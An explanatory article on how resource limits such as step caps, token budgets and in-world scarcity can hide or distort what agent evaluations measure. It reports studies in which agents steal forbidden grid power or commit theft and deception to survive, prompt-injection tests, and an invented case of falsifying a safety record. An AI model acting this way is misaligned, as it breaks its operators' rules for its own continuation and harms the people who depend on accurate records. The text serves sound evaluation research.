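# Resource limits as confounds in evaluations of AI agents' behaviour

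## What a run, a budget and a decision point are

An evaluation of an AI agent is a test in which a language model takes actions as well as producing text. The evaluator gives the model a task and some tools, places it in a simulated environment such as an airline's booking system or a furnished house, and records what it does. Some tests measure skill, while others look for a behaviour, such as breaking a rule when that would help the agent finish the task. Both kinds normally run under limits on steps, text, time or money, and a limit can end the test before the agent reaches the choice the evaluator wanted to observe. The log then shows no rule-breaking, and a reader may attribute this to the agent rather than to the limit.

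A resource limit is a confound when it, rather than the cause under study, could have produced the result, and we can't tell from the result alone which one did. For example, a restaurant whose kitchen closes at nine sells few desserts to guests who arrive at half past eight, because they have little time to order them. An owner who looks only at the receipts may conclude that late diners dislike sweets.

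### One run from first input to score

A run is one attempt by an agent at a simulated task, from its first input to its last action. Other writers call it an episode or a trajectory, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it a trial.

*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a study of why agents fail on five benchmarks, describes a typical task in which an airline customer asks the agent to move tomorrow's flight to the cheapest option. The model's first observation is a prompt that lists its tools and the airline's rules, followed by the customer's request. It replies with an action, a call to the tool that fetches the customer's profile. The simulated booking system executes the call and returns a tool result, which becomes the next observation. The software logs the action and the result. The loop repeats while the agent lists the reservations, searches for cheaper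 flights, works out whether the rules allow a change and calls the tool that makes it. The run stops when the agent sends a closing message with no tool call.

A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, then scores the run. It can read the log or inspect the final state of the environment, and the two can give different results. In Anthropic's example, the agent says it has made a booking, but the grader has to check the database to see whether one exists.

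An agent harness, or scaffold, is the program that feeds the model its inputs and passes on its tool calls. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and its harness together. Claude Opus 4.5's score on the CORE-Bench benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after fixes to the grading and a switch to a less constrained harness. Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed.

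### What can stop a run

A budget is the maximum amount of something countable that a run may use. An in-world resource is a supply inside the simulation, such as energy or cash, and an agent that runs out of it can no longer participate.

| Limit | What it counts | Who usually enforces it | What the agent sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps or turns | Actions, or calls to the model | Environment or evaluation software | A counter, if the evaluator supplies one |
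| Messages | Everything in the conversation, tool results included | Evaluation software | The messages, but not the cap |
| Tool calls | Uses of some or all tools | Environment or harness | The cap, if the instructions state it |
| Tokens | Word fragments that the model reads and writes | Evaluation software | Normally nothing |
| Context window | Text that fits into one call to the model | Model provider; the harness may trim to fit | Missing early text, if the harness drops it |
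| Wall-clock time | Seconds | Evaluation software or harness | Nothing, unless it has a clock and knows the deadline |
| Cost | Tokens multiplied by their price | Evaluation software | Normally nothing |
| In-world resource | Energy, food, cash | Rules of the simulation | Usually the current level |

The same numerical limit can allow an agent very different amounts of activity, depending on what it counts. *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, defines a turn as one call to the model. A message limit also counts prompts and tool results, so an agent that starts from a two-message prompt and makes one tool call per turn gets 14 turns under a 30-message limit. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), a study of agents' memory, counts one tool call as one step on most of its benchmarks. On τ³-bench, where the agent talks to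 a simulated user, it counts turns by the agent, the user and the tools, so a cap of 200 steps allows the agent roughly a hundred turns.

An agent uses up its token budget faster as a run goes on. Inspect counts both input and output tokens by default, and each model call usually includes the whole conversation so far as input. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the thirtieth call alone uses 30,000 and the first thirty together use 465,000. An evaluator can avoid this by counting only output tokens.

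A run can continue after the context window fills, since many harnesses drop or summarise the oldest text. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps at most 20 turns of history in a household simulation where some tasks allow up to 40 steps, so the agent can no longer see its first moves late in a long run.

Clock time also depends on things unrelated to the agent, such as a busy server. Inspect therefore offers a second kind of time limit that excludes time spent waiting for a model connection or retrying failed requests. In the robot benchmark from *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the simulator pauses while the model computes, so slow computation uses no simulated time.

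Different pieces of software can each impose limits on the same run. *PAST-Bench* (2026) runs one model inside several agent harnesses and keeps each harness's own stopping rule. One stops after 30 iterations or 300 seconds, another after 50 iterations or 300 seconds, and a third, Agent-Zero, has 1,200 seconds. A run that times out scores zero, and the benchmark does not repeat it. The difference between two harnesses' scores could therefore come partly from their time limits.

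Song and colleagues describe limits as standard practice, used to contain cost and running time and to penalise inefficient reasoning. According to Inspect's documentation, a model can also get stuck on a task with no realistic prospect of finishing, and a command can hang forever. *RestoreBench* (2026), which tests agents on power-grid simulations, allows 10 manoeuvres and 2,400 seconds, with the stated purpose of cutting off overlong runs before their costs become prohibitive. Limits also help make agents comparable. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* copies its step budgets from earlier baseline agents so that a new agent does not win merely by having more attempts. These are all good reasons to set limits, but none concerns how long an agent needs to reach a particular choice.

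### Three ways for a run to end

A run can end because the agent stops, the scenario finishes or a limit cuts the run off. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, these endings are a reply without a tool call, a completed task and an exhausted step budget. A run is truncated if a limit stops it before the agent or the scenario has finished.

*WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for multilingual agents, caps runs at 30 steps and also stops any agent that repeats the same action five times in a row. A run stopped for repetition is a borderline case. It counts as truncated because the scenario has not ended and the agent has not chosen to stop, although a larger budget might well have led only to more repetition.

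A single success score doesn't show how a run ended. Chen and colleagues required household agents to bring about a particular state, such as a lamp being on, and then file a correct report. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, achieved the required state in almost the same share of 1,000 runs, 40.4% and 39.9%. But full success, which also required the report, was 37.1% for Doubao-Seed-1.8 and 17.4% for InternVL3.5-38B. InternVL3.5-38B often used up its steps without reporting, and such a run scores zero even if the lamp is on, the same as a run in which the agent never found the lamp. Running out of steps is evidence about the agent here, because knowing when to stop was part of what Chen and colleagues were testing.

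The habit of separating a cutoff from a real ending comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. Many of its algorithms estimate the value V of each state, meaning the total reward to expect from there on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ just below 1. After a step that earns reward r, the algorithm moves its estimate towards a target:

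- target = r + γ · V(next state), if the run could continue
- target = r, if the run has truly ended

A simulated robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, with γ = 0.99. If the robot never falls, its value is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. When a step cap stops the run while such a robot is standing, an algorithm that treats the cutoff as a fall leaves out all future points and sets the target to 1. The correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, which includes the points the robot would have earned if the run had continued.

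*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a remedy for each of two kinds of time limit. If the limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. If the limit only divides training into pieces, the algorithm should still include the value of the next state in its learning target at the cutoff. With that correction, a simulated hopping robot trained on runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

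They also found that agents behave differently when they can see how much time is left. In one of their toy problems, a car must reach an exit past a slow queue. Staying in the queue advances the car with 50% probability, while overtaking advances it with 80% probability but carries a 10% risk of a crash. Only agents that could see the remaining time learned to adjust how often they overtook as it ran down. These were small programs trained on one game each, so the result does not carry over directly to language models. It is still a reason to report whether the prompt disclosed the budget, especially in a test of risk-taking.

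OpenAI Gym, for years the usual interface between learning programs and simulated environments, marked both endings with a single flag, "done", and put the cause in a side field that most users overlooked. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, written by the maintainers, reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four search results for tutorials on a popular algorithm handled the difference correctly. From version 0.26 the maintainers replaced "done" with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated". They rejected designs that would have kept old programs running, because those programs would still not have distinguished the two endings. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Gym's successor, describes truncation as a "rather arbitrary cutoff" after which the agent could have kept acting.

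Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains that a limit that is part of the task itself counts as termination under this scheme. Running out of a resource within the environment also counts as termination. The sample environment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, sets "terminated" when a battery is empty and "truncated" when the step cap is reached. This distinction is right for a learning algorithm, but a test of behaviour must also establish whether the agent faced the choice under test, since an agent whose battery runs out early may terminate before facing it.

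### Capability, propensity and the decision point

How much an exhausted budget matters depends on whether the test measures capability or propensity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Propensity is how often an agent shows a behaviour when it has the opportunity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes the difference as what a system can do versus what it tends to do, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the relevant tendency is the one under deployment conditions.

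In a capability test, it may be fair to count running out of budget as a failure. Song and colleagues allowed 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task and verified that every task was solvable within them, so an agent that hit the cap had been less efficient than the task required. Inspect also scores runs that hit a limit, nearly always as incorrect. But some of the inefficiency may come from the tools rather than the agent. With GPT-4.1, exhaustion accounted for 5 of 11 failures on the retail tasks and 5 of 6 on the customer-records tasks. The researchers then redesigned the tools, partly by making one call also return the result of the likely next call. With the same model, failures from exhaustion fell to 0 on the retail tasks and 2 on the customer-records tasks. The counts are small, but the drop is plausible because long tool outputs and extra round trips had been using up the budget.

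In a propensity test, an evaluator might adapt the airline task to find out whether an agent will break the rules and change a ticket when the customer pleads. The decision point is the moment at which the agent can first show or withhold the behaviour under test. In this example, it comes when the agent has seen the ticket's terms and the customer's plea and can either call the tool to change the ticket or refuse. Reach is the share of runs that get to the decision point. On Song and colleagues' retail tasks, agents regularly spent four to seven turns fetching the customer's profile and orders. If the airline task needs a similar opening, a cap of six turns would end many runs before the agent had read the ticket's terms.

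A capability grader would mark those runs as failures because the customer got no new flight. A propensity grader that searches the log for a forbidden change would find none and record the agent as obedient, even though the agent never had to choose whether to make one. The correct entry for such a run is "not observed". Entering a zero instead repeats the learning algorithm's error of treating a cutoff as a fall.

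Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) raise a more general form of this worry in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They criticise current propensity tests for mixing tendency with ability whenever the test situations vary in difficulty. For their own experiments on traits such as risk aversion, they wrote easy questions so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. A tight budget reintroduces difficulty even when the choice itself is simple, because only an agent quick enough to reach the decision point can show what it tends to do there.

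## How a budget can hide the behaviour being measured

An agent can show a behaviour only in a run that gets as far as the decision point. The rate that an evaluator reads off the logs is therefore a product:

observed rate = reach × propensity among the runs that reach the decision

Suppose an evaluator makes N runs, R of them reach the decision point, and the agent misbehaves in F of those. The observed rate of misbehaviour is F/N, which equals R/N × F/R. The fraction R/N is reach, and F/R is the propensity to misbehave among the runs that reached the decision point. A limit that stops runs before that point lowers both R and F, so the observed rate falls even if the propensity stays the same.

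The product is exact only if the agent can't misbehave before the decision point. Otherwise the observed rate has a second term, (1 − reach) × the rate among runs that never arrived. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives figures for both terms, from an experiment that planted cues in agents' surroundings and logged whether the text of each cue reached the agent. For a type of cue labelled "authority", the text reached the agent in 74.2% of about 33,000 runs. The unwanted behaviour occurred in 47.6% of those runs and in 7.1% of the rest, so the overall rate was 0.742 × 47.6% + 0.258 × 7.1%, or about 37%. About 2 of those 37 percentage points came from runs in which the agent never saw the cue. For another type, "injection", the rate without the cue was 0.2%, so the second term is negligible. The product alone is therefore a good approximation for behaviour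 that agents rarely show unprompted.

### Two agents in an invented supply depot

Consider a hypothetical evaluation of which of two agents, A and B, is more likely to falsify a safety record. Each agent runs a simulated supply depot 100 times, with a budget of 40 actions per run. It reads stock files, books in deliveries and prepares orders. The decision point comes once the orders are ready, when a manager messages the agent and asks it to change a failed safety inspection to a pass.

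Agent A starts on the orders almost at once and receives the request in 90 runs. Agent B reads many more files first. In 70 runs it uses up its 40 actions before it receives the request, and in the other 30 it receives it.

| Invented depot example | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that reach the request | 90 | 30 |
| Runs in which the agent falsifies the record | 18 | 12 |
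| Observed rate | 18% | 12% |
| Reach | 90% | 30% |
| Propensity among runs that reach the request | 20% | 40% |

In the cases where the manager asked, B falsified the record twice as often as A, although B's lower observed rate (12% against 18%) makes it look safer.

The gap of −6 percentage points (B minus A) splits into a part due to reach and a part due to propensity. One way to find them is to turn A into B one number at a time. Lowering A's reach from 90% to 30% takes its observed rate from 18% to 6%, a change of −12 points. Raising its propensity from 20% to 40% then takes the rate from 6% to 12%, a change of +6. In the opposite order, propensity comes first and adds 18 points, and reach then takes away 24. Neither order has a better claim than the other, so the usual practice is to average them:

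- reach part = (0.30 − 0.90) × (0.20 + 0.40)/2 = −0.60 × 0.30 = −18 points
- propensity part = (0.40 − 0.20) × (0.90 + 0.30)/2 = 0.20 × 0.60 = +12 points
- total = −18 + 12 = −6 points

Demographers use the same kind of split to compare death rates in populations with different age distributions. The sizes of the two parts depend on how the averaging is done, but in either order the budget makes B look better and B's own behaviour makes it look worse.

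Even the comparison of 40% with 20% is provisional, because B's 30 arriving runs are not a random sample of its 100. They are the runs in which B read few enough files to finish in time. Perhaps B reads less when it is working carelessly, and is also more likely to give in to the manager in those runs. If B would have falsified the record in only 7 of its 70 missing runs, its total would be 19 in 100. A's total would be 20 in 100 if it kept to its 20% rate in its own 10 missing runs, so the two agents would be almost equal. The bias could also run the other way, if reading more made B more willing to falsify the record. An evaluator can put bounds on how many falsifications the missing runs would have added, but can't determine the number from the arriving runs.

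Low reach also makes the estimated rate less precise. Only 30 of B's runs arrive, so its 40% has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 9 points, compared with about 4 points for A's 20%.

### Truncation that differs between models

Real models differ at least as much as the invented agents in how often they hit a cap. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same 600 computer tasks, in which other agents have left contradictory reports. A model has to find out what is true, often from an image such as a dashboard screenshot, then repair the system and hand over the work properly. The reference solutions take about 10 steps on average and never more than 18. Most of the models had a 20-step cap, which Claude Opus 5 hit in 0.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 89.2%.

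The researchers also ran six models with larger caps. A task counts as passed only if the model satisfies every required check.

| Model | Passed, 20 steps | Passed, 30 steps | Passed, 40 steps | Hit the cap, 20 steps | Hit the cap, 40 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 25.7% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 40.7% | 2.5% |
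| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 23.5% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8% | 19.0% | 29.2% | 66.8% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 89.2% | 44.0% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash came fifth of the six models with 20 steps and first with 40. Its 2-point lead over Gemini 3.7 Flash at 40 steps could easily be chance. But 40 steps still cut off 19% of its runs, so Lai and colleagues also gave it 60, which cut off only 3.3%. It then scored 30.7%, which is 3.5 points above Gemini 3.7 Flash's score at 40 steps and harder to attribute to chance. They conclude that the model scored low at 20 steps because its runs were truncated, not because its reasoning was weak. Gemini 3.5 Flash, by contrast, repeated commands and reread files, and doubling its budget still left 44% of its runs unfinished.

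The benchmark's main ranking mixes two step budgets. GPT-6 Astra leads with 28.7% on a budget of 40 steps, while Claude Opus 5 scored 25.2% with only 20. When Opus 5 also has 40 steps, Astra's lead over it shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.7, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores slightly higher than both. Half of Astra's runs took at least 27 steps, so a 20-step cap would have stopped most of them. Lai and colleagues mark the larger budget in their tables, but a reader who looks only at the ranking will miss it.

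Their counts also show that dropping truncated runs can make a model's pass rate look too high. With 20 steps, Gemini 3.7 Flash failed all 244 tasks in which it hit the cap and passed 122 of the other 356. Its pass rate was 20% across all 600 tasks, but would have been 34% with the truncated runs dropped. With 40 steps, it finished nearly every task and passed 27%. The 34% was too high presumably because the tasks that the model could finish in 20 steps were the easier ones.

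How often a model runs out of steps also varies between benchmarks. *BABA-Bench* (2026) gave agents up to 150 actions for long tasks in which they act on behalf of patients. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which often hit the cap in Lai and colleagues' tasks, used 46 steps on average here, and none of its 87 incomplete runs reached the limit. Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs, and Muse Spark 1.2 did so in 33%. Most incomplete runs across all models (744 of 1,053) ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work was still open. An agent that stops early can also miss a decision point, and a bigger budget would do little to prevent that.

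Some apparent budget effects are noise. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested two models on 30 problems under several step and token limits, running each setting three times. With 50 steps and 1,024 tokens, nemotron-3-ultra solved 21 problems in the first run and 27 in each of the other two. Limits stopped 59 of its 71 unsuccessful attempts across all settings, so most of the variation came from how often it reached a limit. The first run alone would have suggested that larger budgets helped, but the low score of 21 was largely due to chance. A change of computing cluster between runs may also have contributed. Lai and colleagues' result looks more reliable, because Gemini 3.7 Flash's score relative to Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted by 9.5 points between 20 and 40 steps, while two complete runs of Gemini 3.7 Flash differed by only 1.6 points (18.7% and 20.3%).

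### Truncation that differs between experimental conditions

An evaluator may also test one model under two conditions, for example with and without a safety instruction. The depot numbers also fit this case if A and B are the same invented agent, except that B is told to check all relevant files before acting. The observed falsification rate is a third lower with the instruction, at 12% instead of 18%. But following the instruction uses up the budget, so the evaluator can't tell from these rates whether it has improved the agent's conduct at all.

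The danger is greatest for treatments that lengthen runs as a side effect, and many do. Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Savings*, studied context compression, in which a harness deletes or summarises older text so that the model has less to read at each call. They ran three models on coding tasks nearly 35,000 times. On repairs to real software projects, the compression policy changed not only how often runs hit a limit but also which limit they hit:

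- When the harness summarised the whole history, GLM-4.7-Flash often reached the time limit. Its success rate fell from 41.0% without compression to 28.3% with free-form summaries.
- When the harness cleared old tool outputs at every step, Devstral-Small-2-24B often reached the step limit. Its success rate fell from 55.7% to 38.7% with clearing alone.

The study scores a run as unsolved if a limit ends it before the model succeeds, so each fall in success can reflect both the information the model lost and the extra time or steps it spent. Satish and colleagues partly checked this on a smaller set of 25 tasks with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Deleting more of the oldest history at a time lowered success by 10.6 points over all attempts, and by 15.4 points when they excluded attempts that hit the time limit. Summarising more at a time raised success by 9.3 points over all attempts, and by 7.4 points with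 the same exclusion. Excluding the timed-out attempts changed the size of both effects but not their direction. It also introduces a selection problem, because it keeps only the attempts that ended in time.

Compression can also lengthen runs that succeed. On a set of command-line tasks, one combined policy raised the average number of model calls by about 180% for Qwen and 152% for Devstral. These figures are rough because they cover only the tasks that the model solved both with and without compression, between 2 and 15 per comparison. If the extra calls were spread evenly, a decision point that normally came at the 15th call would move to about the 42nd for Qwen. Under a cap of 40 calls, a test of whether compression makes an agent less honest would then rarely record the compressed agent's decision.

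Raising reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, can have the same side effect. With a cap of 20 steps, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 20.5% of Lai and colleagues' tasks on low effort and 20.3% on high effort, but it hit the cap in 3.0% of tasks on low effort and 40.7% on high. With 40 steps, the high-effort version passed 27.2%. The low-effort version could have gained about 3 points at most, to 23.5%, if a larger cap had helped only in tasks that hit the old one. The 20-step cap therefore probably hid a benefit of the extra thinking. This is an inference, because the models knew their budget and might have worked differently with a larger one.

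Improving the environment can also lengthen runs. In the medical-records tasks of the *Aegis* study, agents often acted on incomplete patient histories because a tool returned only part of the record. Song and colleagues changed the tool so that it also reported how many records existed. With GPT-4.1, failures from not finding the data fell from 10 to 0 in 30 tasks, but failures from exhausted budgets rose from 0 to 4 because the agents now read enough to run out of tokens. An evaluator who made the same change and then looked for misuse of patient data could find less of it simply because fewer runs reached the point where misuse was possible.

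A fixed budget also affects some kinds of task more than others. Before the changes, exhausted budgets caused many of GPT-4.1's failures in retail and customer-records tasks, but none of its 13 failures in file management. The retail agents mostly ran out of turns, while the customer-records agents ran out of tokens, because a single query could return over 200 cases and the next tool required the agent to write the list out again. If a test of conduct pools such tasks, its average is skewed towards those that agents finish quickly.

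### Truncation that is equal everywhere

Equal truncation doesn't reverse a ranking, but it lowers every measured rate. If both depot agents had reached the request in 30 of 100 runs, A would have falsified the record in 6 runs and B in 12. The evaluation would still have shown correctly that B was twice as likely to falsify, but the gap between them would have shrunk from 20 percentage points to 6. An evaluator who required a rate below 10%, for example, would have wrongly passed A.

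Budgets distort measurements of rare behaviour most, because it can disappear from the results entirely. If an agent misbehaves in 2% of the cases where it has the opportunity, and every run reaches the decision, there is a 13% chance that 100 runs will show no misbehaviour. If only 30% of runs reach the decision, that chance rises to 55%. Comparing several models under the same budget doesn't reveal the problem, since the budget hides misbehaviour equally in all of them.

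### When a limit does not confound

A limit doesn't distort the measured propensity if every agent has faced the request and had time to respond before its run is stopped. This holds even if all 100 runs end at the cap. When the behaviour takes several actions, the agent needs enough actions left after it sees the request. For example, a depot agent that receives the manager's message on its 40th action has seen the request but can't open and edit the record before the cap, so that run should not count towards reach.

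If nearly the same share of runs reach the point where the behaviour can occur, and the same kinds of run get there, an evaluator can still compare agents or conditions, but can't treat the rates as propensities. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested different wordings of a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. GPT-4o-mini encountered the instruction in 90% to 95% of trials whatever the wording, so the large differences in attack success came from how well the model resisted the instruction, not how often it encountered it. Each condition had only 20 trials, but the results clearly separate the two quantities.

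Sometimes the observed rate is the right one to use. If the real depot will also stop its agent after 40 actions, an owner who wants to know how many runs will contain a falsified record should use 18% and 12%. Those figures would mislead the owner if the agent got faster or the budget got larger.

Fixing the budget in advance removes one source of bias, because the evaluator can't stop runs according to how they seem to be going. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats such a cap, for example 30 steps on a shopping benchmark, as an outside interruption. Reaching it should add no information about the eventual outcome beyond what is already in the log. A run that ends because the software couldn't parse the agent's command is different, since the error is a sign that the agent was struggling. But reaching the cap is uninformative only in an analysis that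 takes the log into account. In the depot example, the logs of B's truncated runs are full of file reading, which may well predict how B would have answered the manager. The raw 40% is calculated without that information, so a fixed cap doesn't make it unbiased.

### From task success to conduct

Lai and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Satish and colleagues all measured task success. Their evidence that models, settings and tasks use up budgets at very different speeds also applies to tests of conduct, but the size of the change in pass rates does not. The direction of the error also reverses, so a slow or looping agent that comes last in a test of skill can come first in a test of conduct.

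A step limit is likely to cut off the end of a run, when a model acts on what it has found. With 20 steps, Gemini 3.5 Flash opened more images per task than Claude Opus 5 (3.6 against 3.0) but wrote fewer files (0.3 against 1.1). It investigated, then ran out of steps before it could act. Misconduct usually requires an action. Falsifying a safety record, for example, means writing to a file, so a model that writes few files will also write few false ones.

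Some researchers do not treat a run that stopped too soon as evidence about the agent. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) cut some runs short to save cost, and its grader could score them only if they were labelled as runs the agent had chosen to stop. The researchers declined to add that label because it would mean "converting our own truncation into a claim about the agent's behaviour". *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tests phone-operating agents that face malicious text in apps, and it requires evidence that the agent saw the text. It counts a run without such evidence as failed rather than safe, and it lists very short runs among the causes.

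Including runs in which the agent may not have encountered the test content can change published rates considerably. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested office agents with harmful content planted in their workspace and judged 4,461 runs unsafe and 1,971 safe. In 543 of the safe runs, the agent was not confirmed to have encountered the content. The unsafe share is 69% with those runs included and 76% without them. In most of the 543, the agent had bypassed the planted content, so budgets are only one reason agents fail to reach it.

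Rankings of conduct can change too. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, MiniMax M2.5 showed the unwanted behaviour in 38% of all runs testing "authority" cues, and Qwen3 235B in 34%. But MiniMax saw the cue in 62% of its runs and Qwen in 55%. In those runs the order reverses, with MiniMax at 54% and Qwen at 56%. The margins are small, and an agent can miss a cue simply by never opening the file that contains it. Still, Qwen had the better overall figure because it saw the cue less often, which is also why agent B looked safer in the invented depot.

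## Simulations in which the agent itself can run out of resources

The 40-action budget in the invented depot is a setting in the evaluator's software, unrelated to the manager's request. In other simulations, the shortage is part of the story, and researchers test whether the agent will break a rule when an in-world resource such as power, food or cash runs low.

Scarcity can then affect the number of violations in two ways. It may tempt the agent to break the rule more often, and it may remove the agent early, leaving it fewer turns in which to do so:

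violations per run = turns alive × violations per turn alive

Suppose an agent with plenty of power survives for 20 turns and breaks a rule in 10% of them. When power is short, it survives for only 10 turns but breaks the rule in 20% of them. Both conditions produce 2 violations per run, so an evaluator who counts only violations would conclude that scarcity made no difference.

Whether this happens in a real study depends on how many agents run out of resources, and when. Three studies from 2025 report enough detail to check this. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so their designs are more useful than their rankings.

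### Four agents and a shared battery

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, built a simulation called DECIDE-SIM, in which four copies of one model try to survive for 13 turns. Each agent loses 1 unit of power per turn and shuts down permanently at zero. It can get more power in three ways:

- In the Shared Battery Room, it can draw between 0.5 and 5 units per turn from a battery that all four agents share.
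- At the Grid Access Point, it can take 10 units from a city grid. The prompt forbids this and explains that the grid powers hospitals and homes.
- At the Discussion Table, it can receive power from another agent.

Moving to any of these places takes a whole turn. Agents start with 30, 15 or 10 units each, depending on the condition, and the shared battery starts with the same amount as one agent. The researchers calculate that an agent needs 12.5 units to survive, so agents in the first two conditions can survive without taking anything. In the low-resource condition, each agent is 2.5 units short, and the battery holds exactly enough to make up the shortfall for all four.

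Mohammadi and Yavari ran each of 11 models ten times in each condition, with four agents per run, so each row below describes 40 agents per condition. Violations are uses of the grid, added up over the four agents in a run.

| Model | Violations per run, high resources | Violations per run, low resources | Violations per turn alive, low resources | Agents that ran out, low resources (of 40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
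| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 18.0 | 21.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 13.8 | 0.27 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 8.4 | 0.16 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.4 | 0.11 | 13 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 4.5 | 0.09 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 2.6 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 24 |
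| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 22 |

Only one of 880 agents ran out of resources in the high and medium conditions, compared with 96 of 440 in the low-resource condition. Nearly all of those 96 were copies of the models that used the grid least. Under the simulation's rules, this can't have had much effect, although it looks like the confound described above.

An agent that starts with 10 units can't run out before the tenth turn unless it gives power away, and it needs only one turn to reach the grid. It sees a crisis warning once its power falls below 5 units, which happens around the sixth turn if it takes nothing. Every agent therefore had several turns to use the grid while it was short of power. A single use would have brought its total supply to 20 units, more than enough for 13 turns. Unless they gave power away, the agents that ran out had never used the grid.

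Mohammadi and Yavari don't report the turn in which each agent ran out, and they omit average survival duration from their tables to save space. Under their rules, an agent that runs out misses roughly its last three turns. The 22 Claude 3.5 Haiku agents that ran out therefore missed about 66 of 520 turns, or 13%. Even if they had used the grid in all of those turns, the model's grid use would have risen only from 0.1 to about 7 per run, compared with 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Early endings therefore can't explain the gap between the two models.

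Running out of resources cannot explain why scarcity increased violations in the three models at the top of the table, because none of their agents ran out in the low-resource condition. (The paper's text says that these models failed to survive, but its table shows that all 120 agents survived.) It also cannot explain the effect of a system that told agents they felt guilty after using the grid. The system cut violations in the low-resource condition from 36.0 to 8.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 31.3 to 6.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B, and every agent still survived.

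The low-resource condition also has a smaller shared battery, which two agents can empty in a single turn. After that, agents can get power only from the grid or from gifts, which were very rare. Some of the rise in violations may therefore come from the loss of a permitted alternative to the grid, and not only from the agent's own low power.

### Violations per turn alive

Mohammadi and Yavari divide violations by the number of turns in which agents were active, to make the comparison fairer when some agents live longer than others. This can reverse a ranking. Take two more invented agents, C and D:

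| Invented example | Agent C | Agent D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns alive | 20 | 5 |
| Violations per run | 4 | 2 |
| Violations per turn alive | 0.2 | 0.4 |

C does more harm per run, but D breaks the rule twice as often while it is alive. Harm per run matters to someone who bears the consequences of a whole run, while the rate of rule-breaking while alive is closer to a propensity. In DECIDE-SIM, the 11 models rank in the same order on both measures under low resources, because no agent lost many turns.

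The rate per turn is still misleading when the violation itself keeps the agent alive. Suppose an agent starts with 5 units of power, uses 1 per turn and gains 5 from each violation. With k violations it lives for 5(k + 1) turns, so its rate is k / (5(k + 1)). One violation gives a rate of 0.10, and three give 0.15. Tripling the number of violations raises the rate by only half, because each violation also adds five turns to the denominator. The agent also spends some of those extra turns with plenty of power and little reason to steal, which lowers the rate further.

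This distortion is small in DECIDE-SIM, where using the grid adds about three turns to a ten-turn life, but it could be large in a simulation that runs for hundreds of turns.

### Robots that starved with food left

*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts a robot controlled by a language model in an isolated town with two simulated humans, one of whom owns the robot. Each of the three starts with 15 units of food and can get more only by gift or theft. They need three units a day and can eat one per meal. At the end of each day, an agent loses one health point for every unit it fell short, and it dies when it has no points left. In the example prompt, the robot has three points, so one day without food would kill it. A language model then checks the record for theft, deception, spying and other wrongdoing.

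Fifteen units should last five days. The robots died much sooner, and with most of their food uneaten:

| Model controlling the robot | Days survived | Violations per run | Violations per day | Food left at death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 1.44 | 8.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 12.33 |
| o4-mini | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 10.33 |

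These figures are averages of three runs. Chen and colleagues attribute the early deaths to inadequate feeding rather than a lack of food, so a larger food supply would not have made these runs longer.

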